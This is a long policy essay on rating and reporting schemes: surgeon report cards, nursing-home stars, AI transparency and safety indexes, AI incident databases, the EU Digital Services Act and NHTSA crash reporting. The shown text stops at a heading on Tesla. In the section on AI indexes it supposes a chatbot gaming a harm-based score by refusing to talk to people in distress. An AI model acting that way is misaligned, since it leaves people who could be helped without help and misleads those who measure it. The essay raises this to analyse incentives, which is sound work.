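Even accurate figures can mislead if providers respond by choosing easier cases. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Deaths after surgery are hard to leave out of the records, but a surgeon can lower her death rate by turning away the patients most likely to die. The states adjusted the rates for how ill each patient was, but could use only what their databases recorded. A surgeon learns more than that by examining a patient, so she can still choose patients likely to do better than the adjustment predicts.

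Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this kind of selection in Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. To get a group of patients whom surgeons could not select, they studied everyone over 65 who went into hospital with a heart attack. Nearly everyone who survives the first minutes goes to hospital, regardless of local report cards.

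After the report cards came out, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were less severely ill, by roughly 4% to 5% relative to those in other states, as measured by how much hospital care they had needed the year before. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such fall in severity. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and the increase was entirely among healthier patients.

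Sicker patients did worse. Among those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Hospital spending also rose. The one benefit of the report cards was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, where they may have received better care. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards still did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

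Earlier research on New York had found dramatic improvements in care. But those studies counted only patients who had the operation, so turning away the sickest would have looked like an improvement. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. The estimates of harm have a weakness too, because they assume nothing else set New York and Pennsylvania apart from other states. When Dranove and colleagues allowed for separate trends in the two states, the average rise in heart-failure readmissions disappeared, although the rise among sicker patients remained. The data also end in 1994, too soon to show whether hospitals went on to improve.

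### Evidence that ratings helped

The nursing-home stars influenced families. Skilled Nursing News' *Why Getting an Extra CMS Star Can Boost a SNF's Census* (2018) reported on a study by Marcelo Coca Perraillon and colleagues, who obtained the unpublished scores behind the first ratings and compared homes just above and below each cut-off. Such homes are nearly identical, so a difference in admissions is probably due to the star. In the first six months, four-star homes admitted 4.7% more people than three-star homes, and five-star homes admitted 2.1% more than four-star homes. Over the whole market, one-star homes lost about 8% of their share and five-star homes gained 6.4%.

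There is also some evidence that the ratings affected care. Competition between nearby homes did little to improve quality before 2008, but its effect was significantly stronger once families could see the star ratings. This is what one would expect if homes improved to keep their customers.

How much residents gained depends on which part of a rating they relied on to choose a home. Inspection records came from outsiders, but homes reported their own fall rates, so a family that chose a home for its low fall rate may have gained nothing. The stars would probably have done more good if CMS had used payroll records and hospital claims from the start instead of adding them years later.

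### Scoring AI developers

No government agency gives AI developers star ratings. Researchers and campaigners have produced their own ratings, which rely mostly on what the companies choose to disclose.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish, rates companies on how much they reveal about their main general-purpose model. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Some cover how the company built the model, including the source of the training data and the computing power used to train it. Others cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks. The rest cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and how the company monitors misuse. The researchers share provisional scores with the companies, which can contest them.

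| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers of StarCoder, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The researchers changed their method each time, so the rise and fall in the averages does not necessarily show that companies became more open and then less so. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked the companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of more than 16 indicators each. These disclosures are good evidence that the index got companies to disclose more, at least for a time.

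The 2025 edition added indicators on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and it covered a different set of companies. Several that had scored well in 2024 dropped out, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joined with low scores. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to about 49, so most of the 18-point drop in the overall average came from the change in companies. Some companies' scores still changed sharply, with Meta falling from 60 to 31, the French company Mistral falling from 55 to 18, and IBM rising from 64 to 95.

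The largest American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little to gain from leading. This seems plausible because, although nursing homes gained admissions with an extra star, there is no comparable evidence that AI customers choose a model for its developer's transparency score.

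The transparency index has better incentives than the nursing-home measures in one respect. A home that records a fall may lose points, whereas an AI developer that publishes its misuse figures gains a point however bad the figures are. But a high score shows only that a company has published a lot, not that it is safe. The researchers also have no access to company records, so they cannot tell whether a disclosed figure is true.

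The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades AI companies on safety. For the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, it used public documents and a company questionnaire to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. A panel of eight outside experts then gave letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D-minus. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In the first edition, a year earlier, the highest grade was a C and Meta got an F.

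These grades address a more important question than the transparency scores do, but they depend more on judgement. Two people can check whether a company has published its energy use and reach the same answer, but they may disagree about whether its plan for controlling a superhuman system deserves a D or an F, especially since nobody has tested such a plan. A company that keeps good safety work secret will also get a poor grade, because the panel can't see it.

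Both indexes mainly assess what companies disclose and plan, not how often their products harm people. A rating based on harm would be more useful, but it could create a bad incentive like the one in the surgeons' example. A developer that lost points for conversations that end badly could improve its score by having its chatbot refuse to talk to anyone in distress, including people it might have helped.

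### Counting incidents from the press and the public

The main public evidence on how AI products fail in use comes from databases that draw heavily on news reports. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which encourages submissions with a leaderboard of contributors. An editor reviews each report and, if it is accepted, links it to an existing incident or opens a new one. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, or nearly five per incident.

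Editors link new reports to past incidents by hand. Without these links, a reader might mistake two reports of the same accident for reports of different ones. For example, when a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, one headline gave the number of workers treated as 54, while another gave the number sent to hospital as 24. Russo and colleagues built a tool that compares the text of a new report with past incidents and suggests the most likely matches, which would save the editors time.

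The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to scan news articles from around the world and group those about the same event. It can cover far more articles than human editors, but it can only include failures that journalists have written about. It also uses the OECD's narrower definition of an incident, so the two collections would give different totals even if they drew on the same articles.

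Neither total can be turned into a rate. Suppose that company A has ten times as many users as company B, and that their products are equally safe. In a year, A's product fails 1,000 times and B's 100 times. Journalists find A more interesting and write about 2% of its failures, but only 1% of B's:

A: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 incidents in the database

B: 100 × 0.01 = 1 incident in the database

Company A appears 20 times as dangerous as company B in a count of failures reported in the press. Dividing by the number of users would cut the difference to a factor of two, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the remaining difference was real, because they don't know what share of each company's failures reaches the press. Trends over time are also hard to interpret, since the count rises when more people use AI or when newspapers assign more reporters to it.

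Breaking the totals down by type of harm doesn't help much either. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, none of which covers every incident. Its records are more useful as a collection of cases, which can show that a kind of failure has happened and how. A developer can also check them to see whether someone else has already made the same mistake.

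Developers' own monitoring has gaps too. People reported 38.3% of the known incidents in the generative-AI cloud services mentioned earlier, so automated monitors detected at most 61.7%. Sidhu and colleagues think that providers may be unable to detect some incidents, particularly those whose effects are spread thinly over many people, and would have to rely on reports from the people affected. Monitors may well miss a larger share of incidents involving bad advice than of cloud service faults, because software can more easily detect that a server has stopped responding than that advice is bad.

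### Independent records of AI failures

Payroll records and hospital claims worked as checks because they were created for other purposes. Nursing homes keep payrolls to pay their staff, who would notice missing hours. Hospitals file claims to get paid and have no reason to protect a nursing home's star rating. The government already held both sets of records, and Medicare's patient numbers let investigators trace an injury back to the home where it happened.

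AI developers have no equivalent that covers their failures. Hospitals, police and courts record some of the harm, but their records do not consistently show whether an AI system was involved, or which one. No common number links a hospital patient to a chatbot account, and there are good privacy reasons not to create one. Cloud companies keep their own logs, but some of the largest are also AI developers.

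Anyone with access to a public model can check some claims without the developer's help by rerunning a safety test and comparing the result with the published one. This doesn't work for models that a company uses only internally, and it cannot show how often a failure occurs in ordinary use. Calculating that rate also requires an estimate of total use. Billing records could help for business customers, since developers usually charge them by the amount of text their models process. The records would be less useful for estimating use by consumers, who mostly pay a flat fee or nothing.

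To study an AI product the way the inspector general studied falls, a regulator would need a list of injuries from a source other than the developer and a legal right to look up each case in the developer's logs.

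## Complaints, audits and researcher access under the EU's platform law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders a legal right to see some of the records that online platforms hold. It has applied in full since February 2024 to services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The DSA also gives users several ways to complain and makes the largest companies pay for a yearly audit. It imposes no general duty to report incidents, beyond requiring companies to tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life. Instead, the largest companies must assess each year how their services might harm, for example, public health, elections or children's well-being.

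The law places the heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Each member state also has a regulator. The most important is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. In autumn 2025 it was responsible for 15 of the 25 largest services, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

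| Article | Who starts the process | What the company must do | Which services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Anyone who sees illegal content | Decide on the notice and tell the sender | All that host content |
| 20 | A user whose post or account it restricted, or someone whose notice it rejected | Reconsider, free of charge | Online platforms, except small ones |
| 21 | The same people | Cooperate with an outside dispute body | Online platforms, except small ones |
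| 22 | Organisations that a national regulator has approved | Deal with their notices first | Online platforms, except small ones |
| 37 | The company itself | Pay an outside auditor every year | The largest platforms and search engines |
| 40 | Researchers | Provide data | The largest platforms and search engines |

### Complaints to the platform

A platform that removes a post or closes an account must tell the user and give its reasons, so the user knows there is a decision to contest. The user then has six months to complain to the platform, which must not rely on software alone to decide the complaint.

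According to Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users had contested 165 million platform decisions, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Those reversals corrected many mistakes, but 30% is not the platforms' error rate, because people who think a platform was right seldom complain, and some who think it was wrong don't complain either.

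Most of these disputes are about the companies' own rules. According to Stieffatre, writing for the news service Agence Europe, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced a platform's terms and conditions, and 1% removed content reported as illegal. A complaint therefore usually tests whether a company followed its rules, not whether the rules are good.

### Outside dispute bodies

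A user who is still unhappy can go to a dispute body certified by a national regulator. Its decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025) reported that the centre would in future be funded by charging platforms a fee for each case. Users pay nothing. The centre therefore has a financial reason to attract complaints, and it will probably attract more if users tend to win.

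Appeals Centre Europe received over 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 of these fell within its remit and came with enough information to process. By the end of that period it had decided 10,285, taking 65 days on average.

Appeals Centre Europe found for the user in 88% of the cases it decided. In 7,378 of them, or 72%, it never saw the disputed content. The centre asks the platform for the post, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it can decide for the user by default. In the 2,907 cases where it examined the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2025) gave an earlier figure of over three-quarters for decisions against platforms, which also included defaults.

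| What the user disputed | Cases in which the centre saw the content | Share of those it decided against the platform | Share of all decisions made by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left a post up | About 2,160 | 63% | About a third |
| Platform removed a post | About 590 | 52% | About two-thirds |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | Nearly all |

The default rate depends on who holds the evidence. If a platform has left a post up, the user can send the centre a link to it. Once the platform has removed the post or closed the account, usually only the platform has a copy. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 disputes the centre accepted about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. YouTube at first sent nothing in most cases. According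 to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, it argued that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement.

This also makes the 35% figure for suspended accounts hard to interpret. The platforms may have sent the cases they expected to win, so the rate among the thousands of other cases could be much higher.

The centre hears every week from users who won a default decision and found that it changed nothing. Platforms do not consistently say whether they have complied, but in some cases they have. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude that met its rules, and Meta restored the picture in March.

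Campaign groups have had far less success in getting platforms to act. Three organisations that work against hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 posts that Appeals Centre Europe could review. The centre agreed with them in 68% of cases, but it knows of only a handful in which the platform then did what it recommended. In the rest, the platform rejected the decision or never replied.

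These three groups supplied over a third of the cases the centre reviewed, so the overall 59% partly reflects what they chose to send. Without them it would be roughly 54%. Their cases were still useful as evidence of a pattern. The centre upheld 84% of the complaints from the Slovak group, digiQ, most of them about posts in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. A single user reporting one such post could not have shown that moderation in Slovak was weak. The Commission and the national regulators invited the centre to contribute to a report on the risks that large platforms create, and it passed on examples from all three groups.

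Under Article 22, a national regulator can give "trusted flagger" status to an organisation that has expertise in some kind of illegal content and is independent of the platforms. Platforms must handle its notices first, but they still decide whether to remove anything. The organisation must publish a yearly report, and it can lose the status if too many of its notices are wrong. This is a modest version of the role that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public-interest groups, because the organisation has no power over the outcome.

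### Harms that nobody can complain about

Complaints work best when the victim knows about the harm and the platform can reverse the decision that caused it, as with a closed account. They are also reasonable for hateful posts that stay online, since anyone who sees such a post can report it.

Suppose a video app shows a teenager 200 clips about dieting in a week. The whole sequence may be making her ill, but each clip may comply with the rules, so neither she nor her parents have a decision to appeal. News sites that lose readers because a search engine answers questions itself are in a similar position, as are voters whose feeds slightly favour one party. Nobody can detect such effects from a single case. Appeals Centre Europe rules only on individual disputes and makes no general observations about policy, so even many complaints would not lead it to a finding about how a feed ranks videos.

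The DSA deals with these harms through the yearly risk assessments. But each company writes its own and holds most of the data behind it, so the scheme depends on auditors and researchers who can check the assessment.

### Audits that the company pays for

The company chooses its auditor, but the DSA sets rules meant to keep the auditor independent. An auditor may not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten years running, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If an opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

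These rules leave the main conflict of interest in place. An auditor who is too strict may lose next year's contract, and research in other industries has found that auditors tend to favour whoever pays them.

The 2024 audit of X, formerly Twitter, is a troubling example. The largest platforms must keep a public library of the advertisements they show, which people can search and other software can query through an interface called an API. X said its auditors had reached a positive conclusion on this duty. But the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) on X points out that, according to the same audit report, the auditors could not access the library through the API and found the search results "overly challenging for the average user".

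In the Commission's own tests, X's system took 200 seconds to produce a report. Most of the wait was a deliberate delay, and the Commission's staff found a way to get the same report in 15 seconds without errors. A French researcher had meanwhile collected advertisements that 151 users saw on X and looked for them in the library. He found 52% of one sample and 58% of another.

So the auditors had recorded evidence of a breach and still passed the company. The details in their report were more useful than the verdict because the Commission could use them in its case. X's 2025 audit was less useful because it gave no conclusions on the duties the Commission was already investigating. This may have been prudent, but it removed the outside check where the Commission suspected a breach. X may not be typical, and other auditors may have been stricter. The Commission says it need not accept an audit's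 outcome at face value.

### The fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. Of this, €45 million was for a "verified" badge that misled users about which accounts were authentic, €35 million for failings in its advertising library, and €40 million for obstructing researchers.

Researchers have a right to data that are public on a large platform, and they apply to the company directly. Until spring 2023 Twitter, now X, had given thousands of academics free access to up to 10 million posts a month. Its legal duty to give researchers access began on 28 August 2023, and by the following May it had granted access to 12 of them. The European Commission found that X approved nobody until late January 2024 and left the applications to three employees who also had other work. X rejected some applicants because they were outside the EU, although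 the law contains no such condition. Most of those it rejected got a standard message with little explanation.

Successful applicants received a tenth of the old allowance, for about six months. One had asked for access until September 2026, when his project was due to end, and got it until June 2024. X's terms also banned researchers from scraping (collecting public posts with their own software). Other researchers heard that X had rejected applications and decided that applying would be a waste of time.

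X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026 but also drew up a plan to comply. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists what X promised in July: free access to public data for eligible researchers, faster decisions on applications, a better advertising library and an end to the ban on scraping by those researchers. X has six months to carry this out and must then submit an external audit. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan, although the board of national regulators had advised that it was insufficient because its audit measures were too weak. That objection seems fair, given what happened with the 2024 audit.

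X's appeal continues, according to BSS/AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), and has become a diplomatic dispute. President Trump called the fine censorship. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X in court, and that the Commission said it would defend its decision. Even if X keeps to the timetable, researchers will have waited more than three years for access they were entitled to in August 2023.

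### Access to internal data

Researchers studying what a feed does to a teenager need internal data, such as which videos the system recommended to which users, because public posts alone cannot show this. Since late October 2025 they have been able to request such data under a separate procedure, which Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains. A national regulator first vets the researchers, checking among other things that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If they pass, the regulator sends the platform a formal request on their behalf. Because the platform does not choose who studies it, the procedure is a clear improvement on the way X ran its own scheme.

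Demand for data access looked strong before the procedure opened. In the Irish regulator's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 103 of the 116 researchers who responded planned to apply within a year, with 602 requests between them, according to a summary by Mason Hayes & Curran. But by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the procedure opened, regulators across the EU had received only 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission (2026).

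One team of researchers applied on the first day for data from TikTok. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator rejected the application almost four months later, on five of seven counts. Among other things, the team had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers or shown that they could keep the data secure. Two of them had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so newcomers will probably find it even harder. Some strictness is reasonable when the data may reveal people's private viewing habits, but a regulator can protect users' privacy and still tell applicants early what proof it wants.

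Successful requests seem to be rare. In an undated note, the law firm Matheson said the Irish regulator had not yet sent a platform its first formal request. At least one organisation, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, has apparently obtained vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that it is using this access to study AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above Google's search results. AlgorithmWatch wants to know whether they draw readers away from news sites, a diffuse harm that no complaint would reveal.

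### ChatGPT joins the strictest tier

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, calls it the first chatbot to be designated. The law already covered AI features inside other large services, and the Commission had opened an investigation into sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot built into X. But OpenAI is the first company to come under the strictest rules because of a chatbot of its own. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must then assess its risks, pay for audits, keep a public library of the advertisements it shows and give researchers data.

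It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. OpenAI counts 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT to search the web, over three times the threshold, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may still count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission disagrees, the duties may not cover a conversation in which someone confides in ChatGPT during a crisis, unless ChatGPT also searches the web.

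Designation as a search engine does not give users the complaint rights. The rules on internal complaints, dispute bodies and trusted flaggers apply to online platforms, which publish what their users post. A person who gets dangerous advice from ChatGPT therefore gains no right to complain to Appeals Centre Europe, though the EU's AI Act has its own complaint procedure. A dispute body can recommend that a platform restore a photograph, but it might not help much with bad advice, which the person may already have followed by the time they complain.

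The right to public data is also less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying a social network such as X, because users' conversations with ChatGPT are private. Researchers can put test questions to it, but to learn how often it gives real users harmful advice, they would need the vetted procedure. That procedure suits the problem well in principle, because a team could request a random sample of conversations, with names and identifying details removed, and count the harmful answers, much as observers in airline cockpits count crews' errors. The team would first have to persuade a regulator to grant access, even though some of the conversations would be very private.

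## Crash reports from self-driving car companies

The US scheme for automated cars requires a report on each crash, unlike the EU's platform law, which makes companies assess their risks in general. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, served a Standing General Order on 108 car makers, software developers and other companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Companies have been filing reports under it for more than five years.

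### What the order requires

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in certain areas or conditions. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must keep watching the road.

Companies have to report a crash on a public road if their system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so they can't leave out a crash just because the software handed back control right before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed several of the other reporting rules, effective June 2025.

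| What happened | Which systems | Rule before June 2025 | Rule since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Both | Report in 1 day, update at 10 days | Report in 5 days |
| Airbag deployed | Both | Report in 5 days | Report in 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Self-driving | Report in 5 days | Report in 5 days |
| Other property damage | Self-driving | Report the next month | Report the next month if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
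| No crashes that month | Both | File a report saying so | Nothing to file |

The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice" of the crash, which can come from the car itself, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

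Early in the second Trump administration, some people speculated that NHTSA would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, but the agency only eased it. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. That seems a good reason to drop the deadline. Dropping the monthly report of no crashes is more questionable, because a company that had missed or hidden a crash used to have to put a false statement in writing and can now say nothing.

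In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the scheme for another three years and rejected nearly every change commenters proposed. The current order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) mentions a plan to turn it into a permanent regulation.

The scheme takes little staff time. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year from some 110 companies, with each report taking a company roughly two hours. NHTSA's analysts need about 15 minutes for most reports and two hours for the rest. Their work adds up to some 6,600 hours a year, equivalent to three or four full-time employees.

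NHTSA publishes the reports every month. It removes personal details, and a company can ask it to withhold three other items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the crash narrative.

### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco against a red light, then drove off. Local News Matters' *Cruise fined 500k for filing false report* (2024) reports that the impact knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

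The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by videoconference and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play because of technical difficulties, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Later that day Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video. It also filed its one-day report. The form asked for details from before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's account ended when the car first stopped.

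Cruise also left the dragging out of its ten-day update. NHTSA's *Consent Order* notes that the company first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash.

By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The suspension, on 24 October, was partly for misrepresenting safety information. The department had also met Cruise on 3 October. It said the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging only from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. After the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*.

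A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and reported that staff had meant to show the video instead of describing the dragging themselves. Federal prosecutors went further and charged Cruise with filing a false record to influence an investigation, which Cruise admitted.

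| Date | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine; prosecution deferred for three years if Cruise complies with the terms |

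The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a business in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. The suspension did far more damage because it kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road in its main market. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

The omission came to light because others besides Cruise had evidence. A woman had been injured, an emergency crew had attended the scene, and police were looking for the hit-and-run driver. The car's cameras had recorded the dragging, and once NHTSA had the video, its staff could compare it with the written report. The two regulators also talked to each other, so each could learn things Cruise had not told it.

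Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports, so the reporting order did not itself reveal it. But because the order required a full account, NHTSA could punish the misleading omission as a violation. The order also led Cruise to review its earlier reports and add missing details to four of them, which all covered low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

### The same number of crashes, but different risks

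The order collects crashes but not the miles over which they happened. Suppose two robotaxi companies each report 40 crashes in a year, and that company A's cars drove 10 million miles and company B's drove 2 million:

A: 40 crashes ÷ 10 million miles = 4 crashes per million miles

B: 40 crashes ÷ 2 million miles = 20 crashes per million miles

Companies A and B look equally safe in NHTSA's published data, but B's cars crash five times as often per mile. Even these rates could mislead if A drove mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and B drove in crowded city centres.

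The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious road crashes, recommended in 2017 that companies report miles driven with automation switched on. It gave up after nine years, and NTSB (2026) lists the recommendation as closed because of "unacceptable action" by NHTSA. NHTSA says the order gives early warning of defects and was never meant to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It also says it can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company.

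That is a coherent defence, since one report can be enough to reveal a defect. For example, reports of minor collisions between Waymo cars and gates, chains and similar barriers helped NHTSA identify a fault that led Waymo to recall more than 1,200 vehicles in 2025. But NHTSA's objection that reporting mileage would add to the companies' burden is weak. Its settlement with Cruise required the company to report miles by postal district every 90 days, and any robotaxi operator must already know how far its cars have driven. A separate NHTSA rulemaking listed by the Office of Management and Budget may eventually produce measures for tracking safety outcomes.

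### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

Mileage would not be enough to compare companies that detect different shares of their crashes. If company B's cars alert it to only half of their crashes, its 40 reports represent 80 crashes, and its true rate is 40 per million miles.

This problem is much worse for driver assistance than for robotaxis. A robotaxi company watches its fleet closely, and its cars carry many sensors and send data back, whereas a car maker that has sold its cars to the public may never learn that one has crashed.

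A company may not learn promptly of crashes involving its own driving system. In two fatal crashes in 2024, a Ford with BlueCruise switched on hit a stationary vehicle. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests cars, notes that Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators called a month afterwards. Ford collected data from its cars on BlueCruise's performance, but had not designed this data collection to report crashes.

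Even when a manufacturer knows about a crash, it may not know what its software was doing. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, and the data the car sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before impact. NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* says that without Ford's help, neither the board nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash. The board concluded that the completeness of the driver-assistance data "cannot be assured". It wants new cars to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes automatically and to record what the assistance system was doing. The EU already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems before a crash.

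Consumer Reports proposed a simpler change, which would require any company technically able to monitor its cars to look for crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source. That does not address the proposal, because a company can comply without looking for crashes.

The order can make a company with good crash data look worse than its competitors. When NHTSA published the first ten months of reports in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes. Tesla had many cars on the road with the technology, but its cars also transmitted crash data automatically, which many other makers' cars did not. Readers could not tell how much of Tesla's total was due to better detection rather than danger.

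NHTSA also says that under earlier versions of the order, some companies sometimes reported driver-assistance crashes as self-driving crashes, or the reverse. It says it is working with them on corrections.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal paper written entirely by Waymo employees, compared the company's driverless cars in four cities with estimates for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

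Crashes by human drivers are harder to count than Waymo's, because people often don't tell the police about minor ones, while Waymo must report even a scrape. NHTSA has estimated that about 60% of crashes that only damage property, and 32% of those that cause injuries, never reach police records. The Waymo researchers therefore focused on more serious crashes and raised the human figures to account for unrecorded injuries.

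That adjustment favours Waymo, but Waymo's injury rate is much lower than human drivers' even without it. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians over some distance and the police record 68 of those injuries. A fleet with a 92% lower rate would injure eight, which is still about 88% fewer than the 68 recorded.

The study could not show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. In the United States, there are roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles.

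Insurance claims provide a partial check because the people who make them have no reason to protect Waymo. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) used data from the insurer Swiss Re. In 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with an expected 78 and 26 for human drivers. However, Waymo staff co-wrote this study too.

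In 2024, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, independently reviewed the reports on Waymo's 23 most serious crashes up to that point. In 16 of them, a human driver had hit the Waymo from behind. Lee could check the reports himself because NHTSA publishes them and Waymo generally leaves its descriptions of the crashes readable. He still had to rely on those descriptions, but the Cruise case gives companies a strong reason to make them accurate. Overall, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers is strong, though a fully independent study would make it stronger.

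### Tesla's redactions

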